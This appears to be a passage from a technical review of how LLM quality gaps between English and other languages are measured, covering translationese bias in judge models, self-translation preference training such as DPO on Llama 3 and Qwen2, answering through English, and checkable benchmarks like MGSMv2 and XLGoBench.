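Translationese is the set of traces that translation leaves in a text, such as English word order or literally translated phrases. For example, a Russian answer might say «взять душ», a word-for-word translation of "take a shower", instead of «принять душ». Judge models that don't detect such phrases, or even favor them, will score unnatural answers too high.

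Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, tested this with Belebele texts in 30 languages, 200 per language. They produced a second version of each text by back-translation, which means having software translate it into another language and back again. Judges saw the human version next to the machine version, in both orders. The measure counts only pairs with a consistent choice:

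bias = pairs in which the judge chose the machine version both times / pairs in which it made the same choice both times

If a judge makes the same choice both times for 160 of 200 pairs, and chooses the machine version in 64 of those 160, the bias is 40%. GPT-4o showed little bias in high-resource languages and much more in low-resource ones. The machine versions that won tended to be easier to predict from an English translation of the text and to have internal representations in the model closer to those of English text. This doesn't prove that either property causes the preference.

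People translated the Belebele questions into the other languages, so the human versions probably contain some translationese too. The experiment therefore compares human translation with machine translation, and the judge models could grade text written directly in Hindi or Swahili differently.

The preference could account for part of the shift in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, where the English answers were originals and all the others were translations. If so, the shift might be smaller for answers that a model writes directly in Hindi, unless those also read like translations from English. Zhang and colleagues also trained a judge to separate signs of quality from signs of translation and grade only on the signs of quality, and they report that this greatly reduced the bias.

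### How often researchers check their judges

Researchers check their judge models fairly often, but not necessarily in the languages where errors are most likely. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, as it stood in November 2025, and found 33 papers that used judge models in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human grades or known correct answers in at least one language, 2 checked only whether the judge was consistent, and 8 did not check it.

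One of the 23 papers presents a judge for conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compares it with human ratings only in English. Three of the eight papers that did not check their judge at all used judge models to grade answers in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. The Nepali paper cites earlier work on GPT-4o's multilingual abilities to justify this.

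Using judges from several model families would expose some errors, but 15 of the 33 papers used only one family. OpenAI's GPT models served as judges in 26 papers. If these models share a bias when grading Hindi, for example, agreement among the papers is weak evidence that their results are right.

### Which way the errors push the quality gap

The measured gap contains a term b, the number of points that the judge wrongly takes off an answer in the other language. A shift and a compressed scale together give:

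b = (1 − k) × (R − m) − c

R is the grade that the answer deserves, m is the middle of the scale, k is the share of the distance from the middle that the judge preserves, and c is the number of points it adds to every answer. If k is 0.8, m is 3 and c is 0.3, the errors look like this:

| Deserved grade | Judge's grade | Effect on the gap with English |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 too small |
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.1 too small |
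| 5 | 4.9 | 0.1 too large |

With these numbers, the judge understates the gap for any answer that deserves less than 4.5. The shift and the preference for translated text both hide part of the English advantage, and so does compression when the answers are poor. Only very good answers in a lower-resource language lose points, which can make a gap appear where there is none.

In German, Spanish and French, the average shift is too close to zero to explain a large gap. In Russian, the shift is 0.10 in favour of Russian on a scale from 1 to 5, which corresponds to about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. If the judge on MT-Bench had a similar shift, the measured gap of 2.34 points between Llama 3 8B's English and Russian scores slightly understates the real one.

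The same reasoning applies to the weaker models in *HealMed*. Qwen2.5 72B averaged 4.14 in English and 1.92 in Zulu. A compressed scale would have raised the Zulu score, so the real gap is probably larger than the measured one. For a strong model such as GPT-5.4, which averaged 4.23 in Zulu, the judge's errors could raise or lower the score. Nobody has published these tests for GPT-5.5, the judge in that study, but results from older models suggest that a judge this strong would make smaller errors.

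Judge models that perform very poorly in a language are the main exception. When Prometheus 2 gives a good Malayalam answer a score of 1, it can make the model being graded look far worse than it is. A large gap between English and such a language is weak evidence of worse answers unless people who speak the language have checked a sample of the grades.

If a judge model scores every answer in a language too high or too low by the same amount, the error cancels out when it compares two answers in that language. The difference between the answers can still be hard to detect if the judge compresses its scores into a narrow range or grades inconsistently. A judge that prefers translationese, the unnatural phrasing typical of translated text, can also favour an answer that the model wrote in English and then translated.

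## Comparing answers within one language

To grade a model's English and Russian answers by the same standard, researchers can translate one so that the judge compares two texts in the same language. For example, the model might answer the English sourdough question and translate its answer into Russian. The judge then grades that translation and the model's direct answer to the Russian request. The Russian answer can also be translated into English instead.

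The drawback of this control is that translation itself can make an answer worse or better. Self-translation, in which the model translates its own answers, at least prevents a stronger model from improving them.

### Llama 3's answers before and after translation

Yang and colleagues translated in both directions, using the 100 requests on which Llama 3 8B had scored 9.60 in English, again with GPT-4 as the judge:

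| Language | Direct answer | English answer translated into the language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 8.34 | 9.32 | 0.98 |
| Italian | 6.66 | 8.72 | 2.06 |
| French | 6.43 | 9.17 | 2.74 |
| German | 4.69 | 8.96 | 4.27 |
| Russian | 2.21 | 7.75 | 5.54 |
| Japanese | 0.76 | 7.89 | 7.13 |

When Llama 3 first answered in English and then translated its answer into Russian or Japanese, it could evidently produce texts that GPT-4 rated at almost 8. A low score for direct answers therefore doesn't mean that the model can't write the language.

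In the other direction, answers from the other languages scored 8.03 on average after Llama 3 had translated them into English. Before translation, the six languages averaged 4.85, so the gap with English changes as follows:

gap as first scored = 9.60 − 4.85 = 4.75

gap with all answers in English = 9.60 − 8.03 = 1.57

Two-thirds of the gap disappears when the answers are translated and GPT-4 grades only English text. Part of that difference was judge error, and part came from replies in the wrong language. If Llama 3 answered a Japanese request in English, the judge gave it a very low score the first time, but the same text is acceptable as an answer to the English request. Translation also removes clumsy wording. A Russian answer with wrong case endings can become smooth English, so the 1.57 points leave out some faults that a Russian reader would notice.

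The remaining 1.57 points aren't purely a difference in content either, because only the non-English answers were translated into English. When Llama 3 translated its English answers, their scores fell by 0.28 points in Spanish and 1.85 in Russian, though some of that may be judge error. If translation into English lowered scores as little as translation into Spanish did, worse content would account for about 1.3 points of the gap, but if it lowered them as much as translation into Russian did, translation would account for the whole gap.

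Models usually translate better into English than out of it, but small models make many mistakes in both directions. Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context*, had GPT-5.4 mini check English translations of test questions from many languages. It rated only 40% of those by Llama 3.1 8B as faithful, and 65% of those by GPT-4o mini. Many of the languages have little training text, and some of the errors were only in formatting, so Llama 3's translations from Spanish or German were probably much better than that.

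The mix of languages also affects the gap. For each request, Yang and colleagues chose the answer to translate at random from the six languages other than English. If each language was equally likely, the average original score of 100 such answers would typically vary by only about a quarter of a point by chance. If the answers came only from Spanish, French, German and Russian, the languages used later for training, the gap as first scored would be 4.18 points instead of 4.75, and most of it would still disappear.

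### Direct replies that were already in English

Yang and colleagues argue that their comparison avoids language bias because both answers in each column of their results are in the same language. But some pairs must have mixed languages, because Llama 3 often replied to Japanese and Russian requests in English. In those cases, the judge compared, for example, a Russian translation with an English reply that lost points for its language.

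A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that every reply in the wrong language scored 0 and every reply in the right language was exactly as good as a translated English answer. Then the average score of the direct replies would be the share in the right language times the score of the translations. For Russian, that share would have to be 2.21 / 7.75, or 29%. The table compares these shares with the ones that Nie and colleagues measured for the same model on other requests:

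| Language | Share in the right language that would explain the difference | Share that Nie and colleagues measured |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 89% | 73% |
| French | 70% | 59% |
| German | 52% | 19% |
| Russian | 29% | 28% |
| Japanese | 10% | 14% |

The measured share is higher than the share needed only in Japanese. In the other four languages, replies in the wrong language could account for the whole difference, even if Llama 3's direct answers were as good as the translated ones whenever it used the right language. This doesn't prove that the direct answers were as good. Llama 3 may have replied in German more often on these requests, or GPT-4 may have given some credit for English replies. Either would mean that worse content explains part of the difference. But a gap of 5.54 points in Russian is very weak evidence that Llama 3 gives worse advice in Russian.

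The comparison in English is better evidence because replies are no longer marked down for being in English. It suggests that the difference in content is between 0 and 1.6 points, rather than 4.75.

### Why translated answers won only 57% to 79% of the time

Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the two kinds of answer directly, using 100 pairs in each language. The translated English answers won 57% of the time in Spanish and Italian, 60% in French, 70% in German, 74% in Russian and 79% in Japanese. These win rates are lower than one might expect from score differences of up to seven points on a ten-point scale.

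An average difference in scores doesn't show how often one answer is better. In Spanish, a difference of about one point could mean that each translated answer was slightly better, or that one direct reply in ten was in English and scored 0 while the others were as good as the translations. In the second case, the translated answers would win the pairs with an English reply and about half of the rest, or about 55% of all pairs.

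The same assumptions give these predictions for the other languages:

| Language | Predicted wins | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 55% | 57% |
| Italian | 62% | 57% |
| French | 65% | 60% |
| German | 74% | 70% |
| Russian | 86% | 74% |
| Japanese | 95% | 79% |

With 100 pairs, chance can easily move a result by 8 to 10 percentage points, so the first four predictions fit the results. The Russian and Japanese predictions are clearly too high, most likely because GPT-4 sometimes ignored the language and rated a full English reply above a Russian or Japanese translation that had lost some detail. Ties may also have lowered the figures if they counted as non-wins.

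When both answers were in English, the one originally written in English beat the translated one 72% of the time. No answer lost for being in the wrong language, so the difference must come from better content in the original answers, quality lost in translation, or both.

### Swapping the languages of English and Hindi answers

Jain and Chopra's judge, Command A, gave all five of their models the highest scores in English. To check the judge, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate some of the English answers into Hindi and some of the Hindi answers into English. The original English answers, now in Hindi, still scored higher than the original Hindi answers, now in English.

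The swapped result alone could come from a judge that favours Hindi, and the original result alone could come from one that favours English. Together they rule out both explanations, at least if the judge adds or takes off the same number of points for every text in a language. Let E and H be the quality that the English and Hindi answers deserve, and b the number of points that the judge wrongly takes off Hindi text. Let t be the points that an answer loses when translated into Hindi, and u the points it loses when translated into English. The two results are then:

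original: E > H − b

swapped: E − b − t > H − u

Adding them removes b:

E − H > (t − u) / 2

If translation lowers scores equally in both directions, E must be greater than H, so the English answers were better. If translation into Hindi lowers scores more, as seems likely, the English answers must be better by at least half the difference between the two drops. The conclusion can fail only if translation into English lowers scores more. If t is 0.1 and u is 0.5, for example, the Hindi answers could be up to 0.2 points better than the English ones and both results would still be possible.

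Translation can also improve an answer. Gemini is stronger than some of the models that wrote the answers, and it may have turned awkward Hindi into fluent English, which would make u negative. The Hindi answers lost despite this possible help, which strengthens the case that they were worse.

The conclusion also holds if the judge compresses its Hindi grades, as long as it still gives better Hindi answers higher grades. Suppose, leaving translation losses aside, that the Hindi answers were at least as good as the English ones. The Hindi originals would then score at least as high as the English answers translated into Hindi. Those translations scored higher than the Hindi answers translated into English, which would score at least as high as the English originals. The Hindi originals would therefore outscore the English originals, but they didn't.

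Jain and Chopra's experiment doesn't establish their other conclusion, that the language of an answer has no effect on their judge's score. Suppose the English answers deserve 4.5 and the Hindi ones 3.5, and the judge adds 0.4 points to anything in Hindi. The English and Hindi answers would then score 4.5 and 3.9 in their original languages, and 4.9 and 3.5 after the languages are swapped. The answers originally in English score higher both times, as they did in the experiment, even though the judge is biased towards Hindi.

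The swap covered only a subset of the answers and one pair of languages, so it does not show whether the low scores in Swahili and Hebrew are equally real.

Some of the difference between the answers may be cultural. Jain and Chopra translated all the answers into English and had a judge model label the culture each one reflected. The label usually matched the culture associated with the original language. A week of meatless meals planned in Hindi, for example, might consist mainly of dal and paneer, even after translation into English. A judge rating that plan for an English-speaking user could give it a lower score, even though it would suit many Hindi speakers better.

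Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, found related differences in the advice of newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They took 600 questions about personal conflicts from an online forum and had eight models answer them in twelve languages other than English, then translated the answers into English. They compared these translations with answers the models wrote in English when told to respond as a native speaker of each language.

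One question concerned a boyfriend who meets every criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean answer, translated into English, suggested telling him "I hope you won't hear my feedback as an attack". The answer it wrote in English as a Korean speaker was more confrontational. Across the languages, the translated answers were on average more concrete and more attentive to the other person's feelings than the English ones, and helped more with planning what to do. Won and Hu did not measure which answers were better, and translation may have caused some of the differences. But an answer's substance can clearly differ depending on the language the model wrote it in, even when it is read in English.

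### Training a model on its own gap

If a model's English answers contain something that its answers in other languages lack, the model should be able to learn from the English ones. Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding, the training method for which Yang and colleagues made their comparisons, is based on this idea. The training also serves as an experiment, because what a model learns from its own translated answers can show what was missing before.

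The method starts with 1,000 requests in English, Spanish, French, German and Russian. Llama 3 8B answers all of them and translates its answers, and the software builds two kinds of preference pair:

- For a Russian request, the preferred answer is the English one translated into Russian, and the rejected answer is the direct reply.
- For an English request, the preferred answer is the original English one, and the rejected answer is a reply from another language translated into English.

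The method assumes that the answer from English is better, without having a person or judge model check the pairs. According to GPT-4, this assumption was true in 57% to 79% of cases.

The model then trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization, or DPO, which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. For one pair, the quantity that training reduces is:

preference loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(M(w) / M₀(w)) − ln(M(l) / M₀(l))])

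likelihood loss = −ln M(w) / n

total loss = preference loss + α × likelihood loss

The preferred answer is w and the rejected one is l. M(w) is the probability the model in training gives the whole preferred answer, and M₀(w) is the probability it gave that answer at the start of the round. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β, here 0.1, sets how far the probabilities must move to reduce the loss by a given amount. In the second line, n is the number of tokens in the preferred answer, and α, here 1, sets the weight of the likelihood loss.

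At the start of training, M and M₀ are the same, so both logarithms are 0 and the preference loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training makes the preferred answer about 150 times more probable and the rejected one about 150 times less probable. The logarithms are then about 5 and −5, and the loss falls to −ln σ(0.1 × 10), or 0.31. For an answer of 200 tokens, a 150-fold increase requires the probability of each token to rise by an average of only 2.5%.

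The preference loss could also fall if both answers became less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability dropped faster. The likelihood loss counteracts this because it rises when the preferred answer becomes less probable.

After one pass through the pairs, the improved model answers and translates the requests again to produce new pairs for a second round of training.

If Llama 3 replied to a Russian request in English, the pair has a preferred answer in Russian and a rejected one in English, so it teaches the model to reply in Russian, whatever the answers' content. If Llama 3 replied in Russian, the pair can teach only content and style. An improvement after training on both kinds of pair therefore doesn't show directly which kind produced it.

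### Comparing Llama 3 with Qwen2

Yang and colleagues ran the same procedure on Qwen2 7B, which seldom replies off-target. These are the win rates of both models against GPT-4 Turbo on X-AlpacaEval, in percent, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | English | Spanish | French | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before | 24.90 | 18.08 | 14.18 | 8.65 | 7.81 |
| Llama 3 8B after two rounds | 34.09 | 21.21 | 20.34 | 16.02 | 19.25 |
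| Qwen2 7B before | 24.39 | 13.89 | 15.97 | 11.45 | 14.33 |
| Qwen2 7B after two rounds | 34.84 | 18.99 | 21.03 | 14.11 | 20.28 |

In Russian, Llama 3 gained 11.4 percentage points and Qwen2 gained 6.0. If Llama 3 would otherwise have improved as much as Qwen2, about half of its Russian gain came from replying in the right language. By the same reasoning, the share for German is almost two-thirds. These are rough estimates, since the models differ in other ways. In Spanish, where Llama 3 had already mostly replied in the right language, Qwen2 gained more than Llama 3.

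Direct comparisons between each model and its earlier version show the same contrast. After the first round, Llama 3's wins exceeded its losses by 15.3 percentage points in English and by 61.5 in Russian. For Qwen2, the margin was between 21.0 and 31.2 points in all five languages.

Qwen2's improvement can't come mainly from a change in the language of its replies, so training on translated answers must have taught it something else. The benefit was not specific to the weaker languages, because English improved the most, by 10.5 points. Qwen2's gap between English and Russian grew from 10.1 to 14.6 points. Llama 3's English-Russian gap shrank only from 17.1 to 14.8 points, but with GPT-4o as the judge it fell from 26.8 to 11.4. This difference between judges is consistent with their earlier disagreement about Llama 3's off-target replies.

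Part of what both models learned may have been to write longer answers, which judges tend to prefer. In a follow-up, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, give length-controlled win rates for the same Llama 3 models. A statistical model estimates how often an answer would win if its length had no influence on the judge. With this correction, the average gain after two rounds falls from 7.5 points to 3.1:

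| Llama 3 8B, length-controlled | English | Spanish | French | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 23.48 | 17.52 | 13.58 | 7.74 | 6.37 |
| After two rounds | 27.12 | 15.91 | 15.24 | 12.17 | 13.53 |

The largest gains are now in Russian and German, where Llama 3 had most often replied in English. Spanish answers are slightly worse than before training, and French answers are barely better. One would expect this pattern if the training mostly taught Llama 3 to use the right language and to write more.

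The follow-up also applied the method to a different tuned version of Llama 3 8B, which started with win rates between 11.9% and 13.8% in Spanish, French, German and Russian. Such similar rates suggest that this model seldom replied in English. Its length-controlled average rose by at most 1.6 points, and a second round made results worse in most languages.

### What changed besides the reply language

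Yang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 to imitate the translated English answers without showing it any rejected ones. Its Russian win rate rose from 7.81% to 15.90%, a gain about 70% as large as the full method's, and its German win rate reached 16.68%, slightly higher than with the full method. But its English win rate fell by 3 points. The rejected answers therefore helped mainly in English, where the model learned to avoid whatever made the answers from other languages worse.

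Neither model seems to have acquired much knowledge. MMLU tests 57 school and university subjects with multiple-choice questions, which don't require the model to write. Llama 3's average over six languages rose from 56.7% to 56.9%, and its Russian score from 53.4% to 53.7%. Qwen2's average rose from 63.9% to 64.0%. These changes are smaller than the margin of error. MMLU doesn't measure whether advice is well organized or complete, so the models may still have improved in those ways. But an improved Russian answer about sourdough presumably uses facts the model could already have given in Russian.

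Training also affected replies in Japanese, which was not among the training languages. Before training, translated English answers beat Llama 3's direct Japanese replies 79% of the time. That figure dropped sharply after the first round, and Yang and colleagues connect the drop with a decline in off-target replies, meaning replies in the wrong language. Learning to answer Russian requests in Russian had apparently taught the model to answer Japanese ones in Japanese. Much of the translations' original advantage must therefore have come from direct replies being in the wrong language.

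The method had very different effects in three languages with fewer resources. In a separate run, judged by GPT-4o, Llama 3's win rate over two rounds rose from 2.8% to 28.1% in Thai, from 1.1% to 4.5% in Bengali, and from 1.0% to 2.1% in Swahili. The tenfold increase in Thai after training on so few examples suggests that Llama 3 could already write good Thai answers but usually didn't. It seems to lack that ability in Bengali and Swahili. Using Google Translate instead of self-translation raised the final win rates only to 6.0% in Bengali and 3.5% in Swahili, so better translations didn't solve the problem.

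### Later training methods

Later methods try to give the model a clearer signal about quality. Yang and colleagues' 2025 method has the model write ten answers to each request in the same language and trains it to prefer the best over the worst. The grades come from the model itself, which has already gone through preference training in English. That training makes good answers more probable, so the change in an answer's probability can serve as its grade. The method calculates this change using the English version of the request and an instruction to answer in, say, Russian.

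Two rounds of this method raised the original Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate from 6.4% to 19.2% in Russian, from 17.5% to 23.2% in Spanish and from 13.6% to 20.5% in French. Unlike the older method, it clearly improved answers in the languages in which Llama 3 had mostly replied correctly. Llama 3's ten Spanish answers evidently differed enough in quality for the model to learn from the best ones without an English answer to copy.

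The same follow-up suggests that translating answers with a small model before comparing them can blur the difference between a good answer and a poor one. When the grader worked directly on the French, German, Russian and Spanish answers, GPT-4o agreed with its choice in 61% to 69% of pairs. When the model first translated the answers into English, agreement fell to between 46% and 48%, no better than guessing. Yang and colleagues suspect that translation distorted the answers. However, they had picked the pairs using the grader that worked without translation, which may have given it an advantage.

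*CM-Align* (2025) keeps English as the standard but is more selective about which English answer it uses. It generates several English answers, chooses the one most consistent with the others as a reference, and prefers the answers in other languages that agree with it most. This avoids teaching the model to copy an English answer that happened to be wrong.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, separated the two lessons more explicitly. They used 3,000 requests, each with a good and a poor English answer, and had a GPT-5 model translate everything into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. One older method, CLO, teaches the model to prefer an answer in the language of the request to one in English. Ordinary preference training teaches it to prefer the good Korean answer to the poor Korean one. Their own method ranks all four answers to a Korean request:

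good Korean > good English > poor Korean > poor English

The table shows how often Llama 3 8B, trained in each way, beat the version with instruction tuning alone, in percent:

| Method | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language preference (CLO) | 58.1 | 53.0 | 53.4 | 44.9 | 33.3 |
| Quality preference | 60.4 | 60.4 | 66.0 | 47.0 | 36.9 |
| Ranking of all four | 62.4 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 62.2 | 55.7 |

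In Indonesian and Korean, preferring the right language helped much less than preferring good answers. One likely reason is that instruction tuning had already taught the model to reply in these languages, so mainly the content was left to improve. In Swahili and Bengali, only the full ranking helped, and the reason is less clear. The ranking puts good English answers above poor Swahili ones, which may let the model use what it has learned about quality in English, but GPT-5's translations also gave it better Swahili than it could have written itself.

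### Answering through English

If English answers have better content, a model could help a Russian user without retraining by translating the request into English, answering it in English and translating the answer back. Mazumder and colleagues compared this procedure with direct answers, using the same model for every step. In a second version, the input to the last step included the original question, its English translation and the English reasoning as well as the English answer.

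These are the results for two of their three models on open-ended questions, averaged over languages. The measure, chrF, runs from 0 to 100 and counts how many short sequences of characters an answer shares with a reference answer:

| Model and procedure | Aya | BLEnD | Global PIQA | MKQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 11.27 | 11.91 | 12.46 | 11.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, through English | 9.56 | 9.47 | 11.99 | 13.36 |
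| Llama 3.1 8B, through English with context | 14.26 | 12.14 | 14.31 | 14.62 |
| GPT-4o mini, direct | 15.96 | 22.10 | 15.41 | 23.03 |
| GPT-4o mini, through English | 14.65 | 17.26 | 18.15 | 26.25 |
| GPT-4o mini, through English with context | 15.52 | 17.26 | 18.73 | 27.92 |

The plain version beat direct answers in 6 of 12 cases across the three models. It did better for all three models on MKQA, a set of general factual questions, and worse for all three on Aya, a set of requests written by speakers of six languages. On BLEnD, which covers everyday life in different cultures, it did worse for two of the models. The low scores are normal because a good answer can use quite different words from the reference, but they make small differences hard to interpret.

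Some losses come from translating ambiguous words. Asked in Malay what people usually eat first when they break their fast in Ramadan, one model correctly answered "Dates" in English. The last step, translating the answer back into Malay, turned this into "Tarikh", a calendar date. When that step included the original question, the result was "Kurma", the fruit. Adding this context improved the procedure, which then beat direct answers in 9 of the 12 cases, though direct answers remained better for GPT-4o mini on Aya and BLEnD.

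Errors can also occur at the first step. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) describes an arithmetic problem in which someone sends two letters to each of several people. When the model reasoned in English, it took this to mean two letters in total and got the answer wrong. It answered correctly when it reasoned in the original language.

Translation can still help a great deal when a model handles a language badly. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), a Llama model had to check claims against reliable evidence. Its accuracy was 80% in English and 17.9% in Romanian. When software translated the Romanian material into English, accuracy rose to 50.5%, which closed about half of the gap. A Qwen model that had done better in Romanian, with 34.2%, improved only to 42.6% with translation.

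A translated answer can score higher without having better content, because text translated by a language model can be easier for other models to process. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), 25 models answered the same reading-comprehension questions in several languages. They got 94.1% right with human translations and 97.7% with translations by a language model, close to their 98.8% in English. A translated English answer may likewise be easier for a judge model to process than one written directly in Russian, which would add to any preference for translationese. This advantage is probably limited, because *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found raised levels of translationese even in text that models write directly in languages other than English.

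## Gaps on tasks with checkable answers

A school arithmetic problem has the same answer in English and in Hindi, so a program can check a model's answers in both languages and measure the quality gap as the difference in the percentage correct. Programs can also check whether a model followed simple instructions, such as a request for exactly three bullet points. For an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, a program can check the result, such as whether the right appointment is in the calendar.

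Using tasks with checkable answers largely removes judge error from the measured gap, because 17 is wrong when the correct answer is 18, however lenient a judge might be towards Hindi. But these checks miss most of what makes advice good. A program could search a Russian answer about sourdough for «холодильник» ("refrigerator"), but it would pass an answer that warned against using the refrigerator and ignore wrong case endings in the other words.

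Programs also make mistakes, and some depend on the language. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) compared exact matching with a majority vote of three judge models on questions whose answer is a year. The two methods agreed more than 93% of the time in most languages but only 72% to 83% of the time in East Asian ones, apparently because the matching program mishandled the format of the answers. (Another table in the paper gives overall agreement as 99.95%, so it's unclear how serious the problem was.) Many tests therefore have a model compare an answer with the correct one. This is much easier than grading advice, because the judge doesn't have to know anything about the subject.

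### School mathematics and exam questions

Bajpai and colleagues gave 20 models two tests that exist in English and many other languages. MGSMv2 is a corrected version of MGSM, the arithmetic problems on which Llama 3 often replied in the wrong language, and covers ten languages besides English. MMLU-ProX-Lite has 588 multiple-choice exam questions in each of 29 languages, most with ten options. Every model answered every question ten times in each language. Their gap is simply:

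gap = accuracy in English − average accuracy in the other languages

These are the results for six of the models, in percent. The English figures are the sum of the other two.

| Model | MGSMv2, English | MGSMv2, other languages | Gap | MMLU-ProX-Lite, English | MMLU-ProX-Lite, other languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.7 | 99.3 | 0.4 | 80.7 | 82.1 | −1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.4 | 90.4 | −1.0 | 82.5 | 76.7 | 5.8 |
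| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.6 | 97.0 | 2.6 | 78.9 | 72.3 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 93.3 | 4.1 | 45.8 | 39.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 86.3 | 72.9 | 13.4 | 28.2 | 24.6 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.6 | 25.9 | 24.7 | 16.9 | 14.2 | 2.7 |

Gemini 3 Flash has essentially no gap in school mathematics, while Gemma 3 1B, a model small enough for a phone, solves half of the problems in English and a quarter in other languages. Part of the difference between models comes from how they were run. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 98.2% of the non-English problems with thinking on, meaning that it wrote out its reasoning before answering, and 55.6% with thinking off. On the exam questions, turning thinking off changed its gap from −1.9 to 5.9 points.

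### Ceilings and floors

As the three Gemma 3 models increase in size, the gap shrinks from 24.7 to 4.1 points on one test but grows from 2.7 to 6.4 points on the other.

A model whose English score is close to guessing can show only a small gap between languages, which is called a floor effect. Gemma 3 1B answers 16.9% of the exam questions correctly in English, and guessing among ten options would give 10%. It can lose only about 7 points before it is guessing, and it loses 2.7 of them, or 39%. The 27B model is about 36 points above guessing in English and loses 6.4 of them, or 18%. So the larger model keeps much more of its ability in other languages, although its gap is more than twice as wide. Gemini 3 Flash shows the opposite, a ceiling effect, on MGSMv2, where the problems are too easy to show whether the model is any worse in Telugu.

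Bajpai and colleagues propose a measure that corrects for part of this, the Hardness Adjusted Transfer score, or HAT. For each question, let s be the share of the ten English attempts that were right, and t the average share in the other languages. HAT is the slope of the line through zero that best predicts t from s, times 100:

HAT = 100 × sum of (s × t) / sum of s²

Suppose a weak model always solves two of four problems in English, solves the same two 80% of the time in other languages, and never solves the other two in any language. Its accuracy is 50% in English and 40% elsewhere, a gap of 10 points. A stronger model always solves all four in English and solves each of them 80% of the time elsewhere, a gap of 20 points. HAT is 80 for both models because, in other languages, each solves the problems it can solve in English 80% of the time.

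By this measure, the larger Gemma 3 models do better on both tests. Between the 1B and the 27B version, HAT rises from 47.7 to 95.3 on MGSMv2 and from 58.4 to 77.2 on MMLU-ProX-Lite. However, HAT ignores problems that a model can solve only in Hindi, because a question it never solves in English adds nothing to either sum. When a test is easy for a model, HAT also can't show gaps that might appear on harder questions. Gemini 3 Flash's HAT of 99.6 on MGSMv2, for example, covers only school problems.

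HAT has also risen over time. The median HAT on MMLU-ProX-Lite was 73 for models whose training data ended before January 2025 and 88 for later ones, and on MGSMv2 it rose from 91 to 98. I would not attribute all of this rise to progress, if only because the older group consists of open models, several of them tiny, while the newer group includes Gemini and Claude.

 The newer models may also have met some of the test questions in training.

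### Puzzles of adjustable difficulty

A small difference in reliability can disappear at both ends of the scale. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 0.1% of reasoning steps when a puzzle is in English and in 0.2% when it is in Hindi, and one mistake spoils the answer:

| Steps in the puzzle | Correct in English | Correct in Hindi | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 98% | 1 |
| 500 | 61% | 37% | 24 |
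| 3,000 | 5% | 0.2% | 5 |

On a test of 10-step problems, the model would appear to work equally well in both languages. *XLGoBench* (Jain, Jyothi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by generating puzzles of any length from short templates. Native speakers checked the translations of these templates. In one puzzle, a merchant makes a long series of deals, listed in jumbled order, and the model has to work out the merchant's final wealth. In another, the model follows a sequence of keys from room to room. The rest involve ranking the players in a tournament, finding the shortest chain of friends between two people, and finding the most likely outcomes of a random walk. People and rooms have codes such as A1234 instead of names, and a program checks the answers, so the test needs no judge model.

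Jain, Jyothi and their colleagues tested four models in English and six other languages, with 50 puzzles at each of 20 levels of difficulty. They fitted a curve to each language's accuracy and reported the difference at the level where the two curves were furthest apart. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash, in percentage points, with positive numbers where English was better:

| Puzzle | Hindi | Japanese | Telugu | Chinese |
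|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | 3.5 | 8.6 | 18.6 | −1.8 |
| Rooms and keys | 53.5 | 47.7 | 45.1 | 28.4 |
| Random walk | 5.4 | −4.3 | −1.5 | −8.5 |
| Chain of friends | 16.8 | 3.9 | 20.5 | 12.5 |
| Tournament | 27.5 | 19.4 | 35.3 | 25.0 |

Differences below about 10 points could be due to chance, but the larger ones couldn't. The same model solved over 99% of the MGSMv2 problems in other languages, including Japanese, Telugu and Chinese, so it evidently has a weakness that MGSMv2 didn't reveal.

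The figures show the worst case for each language, since they come from whichever difficulty level had the widest gap between the curves. On easy puzzles, every model was right almost every time in every language, which suggests that the translations were clear. When Jain and colleagues translated templates back into English from the languages with the worst results, accuracy wasn't significantly different from accuracy on the original English templates.

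Models don't always do better in English. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, scored 25 points higher in Chinese than in English at finding chains of friends, and about the same in both languages on the other puzzles. Gemma 4 31B had the smallest gaps on average. The cause of the gaps remains unclear. Most of the models reasoned in English regardless of the puzzle's language, and longer reasoning wasn't clearly associated with smaller gaps.

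Puzzles about following keys through hundreds of rooms have little to do with giving advice. A gap on these puzzles shows that a model handles one language less reliably, but Jain and colleagues point out that equal scores wouldn't rule out a gap in creative writing or sensitivity to nuance.

### Facts recorded in one language

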